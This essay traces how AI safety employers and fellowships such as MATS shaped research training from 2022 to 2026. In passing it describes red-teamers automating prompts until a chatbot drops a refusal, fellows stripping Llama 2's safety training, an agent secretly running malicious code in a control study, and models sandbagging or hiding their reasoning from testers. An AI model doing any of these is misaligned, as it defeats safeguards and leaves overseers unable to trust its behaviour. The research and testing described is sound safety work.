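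Labs have long recruited people from mathematics and physics to retrain them. OpenAI started a six-month Residency in April 2022. Its research track sought people with a record of achievement in another field, such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience, who wanted to become research scientists or research engineers. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the program would teach "the most important practical AI skills in a hands-on way".

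Anthropic's *Resident*, online by 2024, similarly offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of work with a mentor. Applicants had to know Python, linear algebra and calculus, and be able to implement basic deep learning ideas. In 2025 Anthropic's *Join the team* still encouraged people without machine-learning experience to apply, though some roles required it.

OpenAI's 2022 Residency was training mathematicians to run experiments only months after MATS's pilot set out to produce alignment theorists. But neither lab's early residency was specifically for safety, so the programs are weak evidence of what safety teams needed at the time.

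### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship funds outside researchers and runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI was "especially interested in work that is empirically grounded", technically strong and useful to other researchers. Its priorities included safety evaluations, robustness, privacy, ethics, the oversight of AI agents, and serious misuse. By the end, each fellow should have produced something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Benchmarks and datasets are tools for empirical research, though a theorist could write a paper.

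OpenAI welcomed people from computer science, social science, cybersecurity, privacy, human-computer interaction and related fields. It put research ability, technical judgment and execution ahead of credentials. Fellows receive mentorship, a stipend, computing support and credits for using OpenAI's models. They have no access to its internal systems, so they can more easily test how the models behave than study how OpenAI trains them.

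The fellowship is uncertain evidence of what OpenAI wants from its staff, because it supports independent research and the announcement doesn't promise jobs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, the company posted the announcement hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams concerned with highly capable AI. Bad press may also have influenced the timing, although a program with mentors, office space and an application process must have taken more than a few hours to prepare.

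### Anthropic's Residency

The Residency that Anthropic advertised in autumn 2026 is for more senior people: professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies, and senior ("staff"-level) engineers. All should have led ambitious work, but they need no background in machine learning. Anthropic explained that as models improve, the ability "to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, the same range as for the Alignment Science staff post.

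The high pay suggests that Anthropic values research judgment. The call is consistent with what employers told MATS in late 2025, that research taste was scarce, and it gives some early support to their prediction that Connectors would become more valuable. Anthropic's earlier residency also accepted people from other fields but emphasized Python and self-study in deep learning more.

Even so, a job board's summary of the ad from Anthropic (2026) describes the Residency as a route into empirical safety research for people who can implement ideas quickly, so Anthropic is not yet asking for theorists. Applicants take a technical assessment. Residents can also join teams working on security or machine-learning systems, so some may do little alignment research. Although Anthropic selects residents for their ability to set an agenda, they start on problems its researchers have outlined.

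Anthropic also gives residents time to study modern machine learning. A mathematician who joined would be there to learn to run experiments, and one possible mentor, Evan Hubinger, made a similar move. Hubinger, the only mentor in MATS's theory pilot, once worked at MIRI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which creates misaligned models to study them.

OpenAI's fellowship and Anthropic's Residency differed mainly in the career stage they sought. OpenAI wanted researchers with technical judgment who could finish a substantial project in five months. Anthropic wanted people who might soon choose projects for others. A staff job writing mainly definitions, proofs or arguments, with no experiments expected, would show demand for theorists more clearly than either program does.

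Fellowships would struggle to train the people Anthropic wants. The Anthropic Fellows Program, on which the Residency builds, accepts people without a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. But a few months with a mentor cannot give a newcomer a record of leading ambitious work. Anthropic is looking for people with that record in universities and companies, often outside AI safety. If other labs do the same, growing demand for people with judgment may bring more senior outsiders into the field without leading fellowships to train more Connectors.

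Coding agents could improve theorists' chances of being hired. Google DeepMind's safety team lets candidates use them in every engineering interview and expects most who choose not to will fail. As agents take over more of the programming, theorists may be able to run experiments without years of engineering practice. Labs could then hire more theorists, but would probably still expect them to test their ideas.

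### Hires that advertisements miss

Some conceptual thinkers reach the labs by other routes. The philosopher Amanda Askell leads the Anthropic team that shapes Claude's character and is the main author of its constitution, which sets out how the model should think and act. Askell left OpenAI in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic, according to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, so a job ad probably played no part. Carlsmith (2025), who had led a team investigating Open Philanthropy's main beliefs about AI, announced a move to work similar to Askell's in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

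Their work is closer to moral philosophy than to mathematical theory, so labs do employ some conceptual thinkers whom a search of ads for research jobs could easily miss. Both were well established before they took these roles, which fits Kidd's claim that the good Connectors are already known and have jobs.

Transfers within a lab are equally hard to see from outside. Labs fill most production jobs in safety through such transfers, so counting job ads would understate the demand for engineers.

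An ad also doesn't show how many people a lab will hire. Anthropic's Alignment Science notice covers seven topics, including oversight and the welfare of AI models, and applicants indicate which teams interest them. If none of those teams is hiring, the application goes no further for now. One notice may therefore represent many vacancies or very few. Anthropic first published its ad for a program manager in April 2026 and was still updating it seven months later, by which time it could have hired either several people or nobody through the ad.

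Labs can also recruit through their own training programs. When OpenAI launched its Residency, it reported that earlier mentorship programs had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years. Those hires made up one in six of its technical staff.

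## What government AI safety institutes hired for

Governments had almost no jobs for AI safety researchers before 2023. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to build a British team, the responsible department had one AI researcher, he recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). MATS had been running full-scale cohorts for a year by then, so government hiring cannot explain how the first cohorts were trained, though it may have influenced later ones.

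The British government was reacting to ChatGPT. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), called the chatbot's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. According to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), nine leading AI companies agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The government then needed people who could run the tests.

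### The growth of the British institute

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. It aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. In October 2026 it reported over 100 technical staff and said it was "scaling quickly". The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gave a somewhat lower figure of roughly 100 employees in all.

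The institute is small compared with the programs it might hire from. Its whole technical staff is about the size of the Summer 2026 cohort at MATS.

The first recruits were also fairly senior. Hogarth measured progress mainly by the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which totalled 168 in January 2024. If that total covered only the 23 technical researchers, they averaged about seven years each, more than most people would have had straight out of a fellowship.

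The institute now studies whether AI could help people carry out cyberattacks, and whether companies' safeguards against misuse work. Other researchers there examine whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control systems that don't, and whether they could copy themselves or do AI research on their own. The institute also studies how AI influences people and how society could become more resilient to it. It has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The promise came after a new government had disbanded DSIT. Members of the House of Lords had also sought assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum, according to Computer Weekly.

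### How an institute tests a model

Hogarth described the institute's core work as building the capacity to assess AI risks empirically, and most of the jobs follow from that. For example, the institute might want to know whether a new model would make it easier to break into a company's network.

Staff begin with a threat model, an account of who might attack, what they would try to do and where AI would help them. Writing one takes knowledge of real attacks. For biological risks, the institute's engineers work with virologists and biosecurity experts, according to the job posting *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*.

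The next job is to turn the threat into a task with a measurable result. One of the institute's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, according to The New York Times. Dividing the attack into steps lets testers see how far a model gets even when it doesn't finish. Designing the task takes expertise in cybersecurity and experimental design, because testers would learn little about real attacks from a task that is too artificial.

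Engineers then build the test harness, the software that gives the model its task, lets it use tools, records what it does and scores the result. The institute wrote its own library for such tests, Inspect, and released it publicly in May 2024. A harness for hacking tests must also stop the model from attacking anything outside the test. In October 2026 the institute published an update on security changes to its evaluations and on the work that remained.

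A single run of the test may underestimate what the model can do. Performance depends partly on the scaffold, the additional software that lets a model plan, use tools and retry after a mistake, so testers try many scaffolds to find the model's best performance. Testing safeguards takes similar persistence. The New York Times watched the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, question a chatbot that refused to give dangerous information. The team then did work typical of an Iterator, using an algorithm to send the chatbot thousands of prompts until it answered.

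Interpreting the score takes statistics and research judgment. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning. They may find that the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. A model may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it could. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described new statistical methods for judging how reliable evaluators are, and ways to analyze the full record of an AI agent's actions.

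Finally, staff explain the findings to the developer, to officials and sometimes to the public. They need to write quickly and clearly for people who don't build AI systems. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which would have been hard without most of the software ready.

A theorist could help develop the threat model, or work out what a failed attack proves about a model that may be hiding its abilities. But building and running the tests takes more people. IFP estimated what the American counterpart would need in order to do everything the government had asked of it. Leaving aside computing, contracts and support staff, about three quarters of the cost was for developing evaluations and standards, running evaluations and monitoring the field. IFP thought the number of engineers could fall once the tests existed, since a test might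 last many years. That seems optimistic, because models are improving quickly and a test that every new model passes has to be replaced.

### Engineers and scientists in London

The AI Security Institute was recruiting both research engineers and research scientists by May 2024, and it still used both titles in 2026. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice, which closed in June 2026, describes both jobs on the Model Transparency team. The team studies whether people can still rely on tests and monitoring when AI systems detect that they are being tested or hide their reasoning.

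| | Research scientist | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Propose and design experiments, analyze them, write up the evidence | Build the systems that make experiments possible and fast |
| Required experience | Hands-on research with large language models | Software that supports machine-learning research; work with language models at scale |
| Code | Research code for experiments | Production-quality Python |
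| Other requirements | Research taste; ability to find flaws in safety claims | Understanding of what research scientists need |
| Helpful but not required | Knowledge of alignment literature; training at MATS or similar | Work with very large models; open-source contributions |

Both jobs require a record of relevant work and the ability to supervise AI agents. The institute accepts people who fall between the two roles and asks applicants which one they lean towards. Even the scientist must be able to write code for machine-learning experiments, so a pure theorist would not qualify for either job.

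The institute mentions MATS only for scientist roles. This fits what a fellowship can offer, mainly research experience rather than practice in software engineering. The mention is also unusually direct evidence that an employer values the training, but it doesn't show that MATS changed the training to suit the institute.

Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team, took part in MATS under Neel Nanda in Winter 2023–24, according to the program. Bloom wrote SAE Lens, a software package for interpretability research, and used to maintain another, TransformerLens. Bloom's experience in research and tool-building covers much of what the institute now seeks in its two roles.

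Jay Bailey joined MATS in Summer 2022, before the institute existed, and later worked at the institute, gaining experience evaluating frontier language models. MATS now lists Bailey at Arcadia Impact.

Salaries at the institute mostly range from £65,000 to £145,000. The institute expected to fill the Model Transparency posts at £85,000 to £95,000, or up to £115,000 for exceptional candidates. About half of the usual offer is a technical allowance, paid on top of a base salary of £44,195. Even the top of the institute's usual range is far below what Anthropic offers alignment researchers. The New York Times reported that many of the staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some called their time in government a "tour of duty".

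Security rules narrow the field of candidates further, for some jobs more than others. The Model Transparency posts, which involve studying whether models hide their reasoning, may be open to people of any nationality. Recruits need a basic security check, and the institute strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. The chemical and biological software post, which involves building systems to test models' knowledge of pathogens, is for UK nationals only and requires a higher clearance, which the institute sponsors.

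### Limits in the United States and Europe

The US AI Safety Institute began in 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center has looked for much the same skills as the British institute. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* describes a job that includes developing evaluations, building the software for them, and explaining the results to officials. Applicants at the lower of its two grades need a year of specialized experience, including technical AI research or building software systems. No degree, even a doctorate, can substitute for that year, but unpaid experience counts. The main phase of MATS is much too short to meet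 the requirement, though a fellow who stayed for a long extension might qualify.

The notice refers to a "severe shortage of candidates". This is one of the legal grounds on which a federal agency may use a faster hiring procedure, as NIST did here, so the phrase may be weaker evidence of demand than it sounds. By 30 September 2026 the center had six teams, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* stated that none of them was hiring.

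Money is one likely reason. Congress gave the center $10 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Each year's sum was about an eighth of the British institute's budget. IFP put the center's working budget at about $15 million, including a loan from a government technology fund, and estimated that it needed $84 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the experts who test models could easily earn more in private companies. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research scientist post at $120,579 to $195,200. The top of that range nearly matches the British institute's maximum salary.

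The center has also been an unstable employer. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for" after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST. It survived, but in April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026).

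Every job at the center requires US citizenship, which rules out many fellows in an international program. One NIST notice, for a specialist in offensive cyber operations, also requires a current top-secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence. A newcomer would rarely have this clearance, and no fellowship can grant it.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a different kind of employer because it is a regulator. It oversees the AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose models, so it needs lawyers and policy officials as well as people who can judge a company's technical evidence. Commission jobs normally go to EU citizens, which may help explain why the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 had trouble finding European citizens who knew about AI.

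American demand is thus easy to overestimate. The US center has more testing to do than its staff can manage, but it has no money to hire the experimenters it needs. Fellows who trained for it in early 2026 would have found every team closed to applicants by the autumn.

### Grants for theory

The British institute is more interested in theory than its job notices suggest. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, formerly led a safety team at Google DeepMind and is best known for debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them. The hope is that recognizing a flaw an opponent has pointed out is easier than solving the original problem.

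Debate draws on complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation problems require. In the 2018 paper that introduced debate, Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle questions believed to be far too hard for the judge alone. Real debaters are not perfect, and whether training would reward them for honesty is partly a question of game theory, the study of how the best strategy depends on what others do. Experiments can show how today's models behave in debates, but a proof could apply to models that nobody has built yet.

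The AI Security Institute pays for such work largely through grants. Its Alignment Project, which opened to applicants in 2025, invited proposals in complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cryptography, as well as in experimental subjects such as interpretability. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects and said that contributions from new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. The range of subjects shows that the institute was willing to support theorists, but not how much of the money went to them.

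A grant helps someone leaving a fellowship much less than a job does. A professor of complexity theory can take the money, stay at the university and spend part of the week on alignment. The professor may hire a student or a postdoctoral researcher, but will probably prefer a strong mathematician to a strong MATS fellow. The institute gets the theory it wants without creating many posts for people trained as alignment theorists. Its alignment team may still have some of these posts, since they would not appear in the job notices for Model Transparency and other teams.

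This division of work has a practical reason. People who test an unreleased model need access to it, secure computers and sometimes a clearance, so the institute has to employ them or supervise them closely, whereas a mathematician can study an idealized debate from anywhere. The institute's preference for hiring experimenters therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a low opinion of theory, although the same preference might at a lab that regards AI research as an empirical science.

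The difference between jobs and grants matters for the fellowships because a program that followed only the institute's vacancies would train people to build and run tests. Following its research interests as well would mean training some mathematicians, then helping them find university posts or grants of their own.

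## What the programs trained people in, 2022 to 2026

MATS moved most of its training from theory to experiments between 2022 and the winter of 2023–24. When this shift was largely complete, MATS had not yet interviewed employers about their needs, and the British institute had only just begun to hire. MATS still teaches theory, and it has grown so much that it may train as many theorists now as it did in 2022.

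Nobody has published a consistent record of what fellows worked on. MATS named the mentors for its early cohorts, gave rough shares of projects or research for later ones, and published applicants' track choices for Summer 2026.

| Cohort | Fellows | What the figures count | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | Mentors named in advance | Three of six worked mainly on theory |
| Winter 2022–23 | No figure | Mentors named in advance | At least five of 17 worked mainly on theory |
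| Summer 2023 | 60 | Projects | About a third evaluations and demonstrations; a fifth mechanistic interpretability; some agent foundations |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Fellows' research | 44% interpretability; 18% evaluations and demonstrations; 17% oversight and control |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% interpretability; 17% evaluations and demonstrations; 27% oversight and control |
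| Winter 2025 | About 80 | No figures | Less interpretability; more evaluations, oversight and control |
| Summer 2026 | 120 planned | Track choices of the 126 people with offers | 107 chose Empirical; 36 chose Theory; some chose both |

The first two rows group mentors roughly by their best-known work at the time. A count of mentors can also differ a lot from a count of fellows. In Winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda alone supervised 10 of the 63 fellows, far more than most mentors did. The table therefore shows the direction of change fairly well, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much changed from one cohort to the next.

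### Two kinds of mentor in 2022

By May 2022, SERI MATS had named six mentors for its first full-scale cohort. John Wentworth was looking for a mathematical account of how agents form abstract concepts. Stuart Armstrong studied how an AI system could learn what people value, and Evan Hubinger analyzed how a trained system might come to pursue its own goals. Beth Barnes, Leo Gao and Alex Gray worked more closely with language models.

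Fellows read about and discussed one research agenda, then spent two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. Those who did well went on to the research phase in Berkeley.

MATS lists two pieces of research from the cohort, both experimental. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings of text that made GPT models behave strangely, including one that led a model to insult Watkins. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda studied how small neural networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. They used representation theory, a branch of algebra, to propose an algorithm the networks might have learned, then tested the proposal by examining the networks and disabling parts of them. These two pieces are a poor guide to what 31 fellows did, especially as theoretical work can take years to produce a paper.

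For Winter 2022–23, SERI MATS named 17 mentors. At least five were known mainly for theory: Wentworth, Armstrong, Andrew Critch, Vanessa Kosoy and Nate Soares. Soares and Vivek Hebbar ran a stream on "consequentialist cognition", roughly how a mind chooses actions for their consequences. One of their application problems began "Solve alignment given these relaxations" (simplifying assumptions). The other mentors included Nanda, Owain Evans and Dan Hendrycks, who ran experiments on neural networks.

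MATS also planned workshops on model-building and rationality for that cohort. It named 13 organizations where alumni might look for work, including MIRI and ARC as well as the frontier labs, which suggests that in late 2022 MATS still expected theorists to find employers.

### The turn to experiments in 2023

The Summer 2023 cohort worked in 12 research areas, according to MATS. About a third of the projects evaluated AI models or demonstrated what they could do. Another fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal steps a model takes to produce its answers. The remaining ten or so areas, including agent foundations, accounted for a little under half. Some of these were also experimental, such as activation engineering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activity as it runs.

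Papers on MATS's list for the cohort give an idea of what fellows learned to do. In one, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and left its general abilities intact. They concluded that safety training cannot prevent misuse once a company has released a model for anyone to modify.

A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes interpretability research difficult. To address this, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, to break a language model's internal activity into more understandable features. Their paper has more than 1,000 citations, the most of any on the list.

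Fellows also ran an experiment on debate, a theoretical proposal that Geoffrey Irving and others had analyzed mathematically in 2018. Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate before judges who had less information. Human judges reached the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent using a simpler method. When other AI models were the judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

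Some of the work was still theoretical. Another paper on the list concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes hard for it. The paper gives a geometric explanation of why this happens in reinforcement learning and derives a rule for stopping training early enough to avoid the problem. It also reports experiments, so even this paper would be hard to classify as either theoretical or empirical.

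Government hiring cannot explain the interest in evaluations, which began before the British institute was created in November 2023. The share of MATS research on evaluations then seems to have fallen from about a third to 18 percent during the winter when the institute was recruiting people to run them. One figure counts projects and the other counts fellows' research, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Still, there is no sign that MATS responded quickly to the new employer.

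By the Winter 2023–24 cohort, interpretability, evaluations, oversight and control made up 79 percent of MATS fellows' research. MATS considered the cohort its most empirical so far. The remaining 21 percent, equivalent to about 13 of the 63 fellows, would have included most of the theoretical work.

The choice of mentors also shows the change. Of the five theorists on the previous winter's list, only Kosoy was a mentor in Winter 2023–24. New mentors included Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems; David "davidad" Dalrymple, who works on mathematical guarantees of safety; and the mathematician Daniel Murfet. So MATS was still recruiting people with theoretical interests, but it was adding experimenters faster.

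A list of names may not show when a mentor changes methods. Hubinger mentored fellows in both 2022 and early 2024, but had moved from MIRI to Anthropic in between and was testing models for misalignment by 2024. The two groups of fellows would have received quite different training. An error in the other direction is also possible. Murfet applied an advanced mathematical theory of learning to how neural networks develop, and MATS may have counted this as interpretability.

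Nanda's preparatory course that winter trained 30 participants in experimental work. For three weeks, they watched Nanda do research live, read important interpretability papers and wrote code in pairs. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint, and ten of them continued to the main program.

MATS also held a workshop on evaluating language models and 12 seminars by guest speakers. Kosoy gave one of the seminars, so fellows in every stream could at least hear about theory, though most of the other speakers worked on experiments.

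### Changes within empirical research, 2024 and 2025

For Summer 2024, MATS planned to cut interpretability from 44 to 35 percent of fellows' research, raise oversight and control from 17 to 27 percent, and cut evaluations by one percentage point. These three areas would make up 79 percent of the total, as in the previous cohort, so the plan mostly moved fellows from one kind of experiment to another.

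The remaining 21 percent of fellows were spread across more subjects than before. MATS brought in at least four governance mentors that summer, so the share of fellows working on theory probably fell, unless the governance places came from another subject. But MATS also grew to about 90 fellows, so 21 percent was now about 19 people instead of 13. That left room for several governance fellows without reducing the number of theorists.

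One paper on MATS's list from Summer 2024 is clearly theoretical. Jack Foxabbott, a fellow in the cohort, and three colleagues studied AI agents that reason about the beliefs and intentions of others. They extended a type of diagram that represents the decisions of several agents, so that the agents can have incomplete information and disagree about what the others are like. They then proved that equilibria exist in this setting. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies that no agent has a reason to abandon alone. Most of the other papers on the list report experiments on neural networks.

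In Winter 2025, MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share again in favor of evaluations and of oversight and control. It could be selective because 87 prospective mentors had asked for 223 fellows, and the cohort had room for about 80.

In one control project from the cohort, Aryan Bhatt and colleagues built 257 system administration tasks and had an AI agent attempt them while secretly trying to run malicious code. Their best defense was to get several versions of a suspicious action from the agent and compare them. This cut the attack success rate from 58 to 7 percent and made an honest agent only 5 percent less useful.

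Employers' general preference for Iterators cannot explain these later changes, because interpretability and control teams both need Iterators, who are quick at experiments. If employers influenced the balance between these topics, they must have made more specific requests than the ones in MATS's interviews.

### What applicants chose in 2026

Applicants to MATS for Summer 2026 chose from five tracks, which MATS has since reorganized into seven. The two largest were Empirical and Theory. For each track, MATS counted how many of the applicants who chose it reached each stage.

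| Stage | All applicants | Chose Empirical | Chose Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 |
| Applied to particular streams | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| Appeared on at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

The last two columns overlap because applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 126 people with offers, 107 had chosen Empirical and 36 had chosen Theory. Only 19 had not chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36, and possibly all of them, had chosen both.

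These counts do not show how many fellows worked on theory. Someone who chose both tracks may have spent the summer proving theorems or testing language models. Some of the 19 may have chosen only a policy track. Several streams also combine theory with experiments, so even with a list of who joined which stream, some fellows would be hard to classify.

If theory streams took only people who had chosen the Theory track, they had at most 36 fellows, or 29 percent of those with offers. In Winter 2023–24, theory's share was at most about 21 percent, if none of it was counted under interpretability or the other empirical headings. The share could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same between the two cohorts. The clear drop came earlier, after the 2021 pilot, which was entirely about theory.

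Nearly a third of applicants chose Theory, as did about the same proportion of people who received offers. Among people who applied to particular streams, 33 percent of those who chose Theory made it onto a ranked list, compared with 23 percent of those who chose Empirical. But only 48 percent of the ranked Theory applicants then received an offer, compared with 73 percent of the ranked Empirical applicants.

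The result was a waiting list of 63 people, of whom 39 had chosen Theory and 40 Empirical. The 39 may have been waitlisted because theory streams had few places and ranked several good applicants for each. If so, MATS turned away people theory mentors would have been willing to supervise. But many of the 39 may instead have been ranked low by empirical streams, and the counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

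In MATS's own figures, people in the Theory track had higher success rates at only one stage, the move onto a ranked list, though MATS concluded that they had higher rates at most stages.

### The theory that remains

Abram Demski led an agent foundations stream at MATS in Summer 2026. The stream looked for the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI system, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Demski discussed possible topics with each fellow and aimed to settle on one by the second week. Fellows then met Demski individually for an hour a week and joined a two-hour group meeting.

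According to the stream's description, an applicant's suitability was roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". A good philosopher with hardly any mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, while a good mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems matter. Either could still be an acceptable fit. These skills are very different from the practical machine-learning experience that most of the frontier labs' advertisements emphasized.

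The Alignment Research Center ran another stream at its Berkeley offices for people with a strong background in mathematics. The center wants a theory from which researchers could derive explanations of what parts of a neural network do, whereas an experimenter in interpretability might disable a part to test a guess about what it does. Most of the center's fellows worked on more than one project, and some had more than one mentor.

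The center's stream shows why the figures for earlier years are hard to interpret. Its subject is interpretability and its method is theory, so MATS could have counted the same fellow under either one, depending on whether it classified fellows by subject or by method.

MATS also offered theory earlier in the year. At least two streams on its Winter 2026 list are labelled Theory, and one of those is also labelled Empirical.

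The empirical side covers many more topics than it did in 2022. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream with projects on oversight, control, interpretability, security and resistance to attack. Some of its mentors study how to train a model's character, or how models exploit flaws in their training rewards. The largest group of mentors, which MATS calls the megastream, also covers the welfare of AI models, a partly philosophical topic that it approaches through empirical research on language models.

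MATS's full name has changed along with the program's contents. In 2022 it was ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. By 2024 it was ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and the ampersand made theory one part of the subject instead of the whole. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), written by an applicant, still used this version in December 2025. By the time MATS analyzed its Summer 2026 admissions, the name was Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

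The new name kept the initials but dropped the word "theory", though MATS kept a Theory track. Most of the program had shifted to experiments at least two years before the renaming, so the new name is better evidence of how MATS now wants to present itself than of when the training changed.

### A smaller share of a larger program

Theory could make up a much smaller share of MATS even if the number of fellows working on it hasn't fallen. Suppose 15 fellows worked on theory in Summer 2022, about half of the cohort. The same number would be an eighth of the 120 fellows planned for Summer 2026. Since MATS now runs three cohorts a year, it could even be training more theorists a year than in 2022.

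The figure of 15 is only an illustration, because MATS did not publish the number of theory fellows for either cohort. That number could have grown, since the limit of 36 for Summer 2026 is higher than the total number of fellows in Summer 2022. The published counts are also consistent with a fall to a handful.

If MATS had closed theory streams to make room for experimenters, it must have judged theory less valuable than what replaced it, and employers' wishes might have been the reason. If it kept its theory places and added empirical ones, it was only deciding where to grow. Employers could have influenced that decision too, but no theorist would have lost a place because of it.

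Four of the five theorists on the Winter 2022–23 mentor list left, which looks more like replacement than growth. However, they may have left for their own reasons, and the new mentors with theoretical interests may have taken on just as many fellows. The 2024 and 2025 changes look more like growth and rebalancing, because the areas outside the three main empirical ones kept their planned share of a larger cohort.

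### Other programs

In December 2026, Garg looked beyond MATS in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg had been applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and wanted to know what the field was training people to do. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each one with its research themes. Pivotal is a London research fellowship, and AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects that their leaders propose.

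Garg sees each fellowship project as a bet on a line of research, so a collection of projects should show where senior researchers think newcomers ought to work. Public lists are well suited to this question but less useful for finding out what fellows learned, because one project may attract five people and another nobody.

The four programs are also hard to combine because they list their work in different units. A MATS stream can contain dozens of projects, while SPAR lists every project separately, with 137 for Spring 2026. If each entry counts once, a part-time, remote SPAR project has the same weight as a whole stream of full-time MATS fellows. The total would then reflect SPAR more than where fellows spend most of their time.

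Themes also overlap. One SPAR project, led by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley, aims to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop harmful actions before they happen. SPAR tags it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. When a project can have several themes, their shares may add up to more than 100 percent, and a large share for one theme does not mean the others have lost projects.

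SPAR's range of subjects has grown in the meantime. For Spring 2026, it accepted any project that might help the arrival of very powerful AI go well, including work on biosecurity for the first time. One mentor proposed a study of how regulators might screen orders for synthetic DNA. Additions like this reduce the shares of theory projects and machine-learning experiments, even if the number of each stays the same.

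PIBBSS recruits researchers from other sciences, many of whom have little reason to start with language models. Yet it reported that its fellows' projects in 2024 engaged more with present-day machine-learning systems than those in 2023 had. MATS had moved in the same direction about a year earlier. Employers' demand could explain both changes, but so could the spread of capable models that anyone could study.

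The two programs were not fully independent either. PIBBSS fellows in 2024 worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center that MATS's leaders had helped found in 2023. The fellows shared a building with empirical safety researchers and may have picked up those researchers' interests through informal conversation.

ERA planned for about two thirds of its 2024 fellows to work on governance, including technical governance, while MATS was still struggling to find governance mentors. Both programs could see that the labs wanted experimenters, so the labs' demand did not determine what every program taught. ERA may have been preparing people for other employers, such as governments and think tanks, which were also hiring.

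## How employers influence who is admitted and what they work on

Employers influence MATS most directly through its mentors, many of whom work for a lab or a safety organization. Mentors choose fellows and propose projects. MATS has also changed its admissions policy after asking employers what they needed, tested applicants' programming, and given employers months to watch possible recruits at work. Some of these practices would favor experimenters even if nobody were hiring.

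### The decision to favor Iterators

After the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues concluded that MATS should weight its intake towards Iterators, avoid decisions that might select strongly against Amplifiers, and give Connectors room to develop in their own way, with plenty of contact with other people in the field.

Iterators were preferred because they are "comparatively easy to identify, train, and place" in existing AI safety labs. Of these three reasons, only ease of placement depends on employers. A program that did not aim to place people in jobs might still prefer those who are easy to identify and train.

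Recognizing talent mattered a lot because the main phase lasted ten weeks and most of the skills take years to learn. Yams and colleagues thought it more reliable to admit people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. Strong Iterators are easy to identify from their records. Yams and colleagues argued that the better Iterator of two postdocs with equal time in academia is the one with substantially more papers or code contributions of similar quality, and that the better of two people with the same coding test score is the one who finished sooner. These rules are crude, since a fast programmer may choose poor experiments, but MATS could apply them to hundreds of people.

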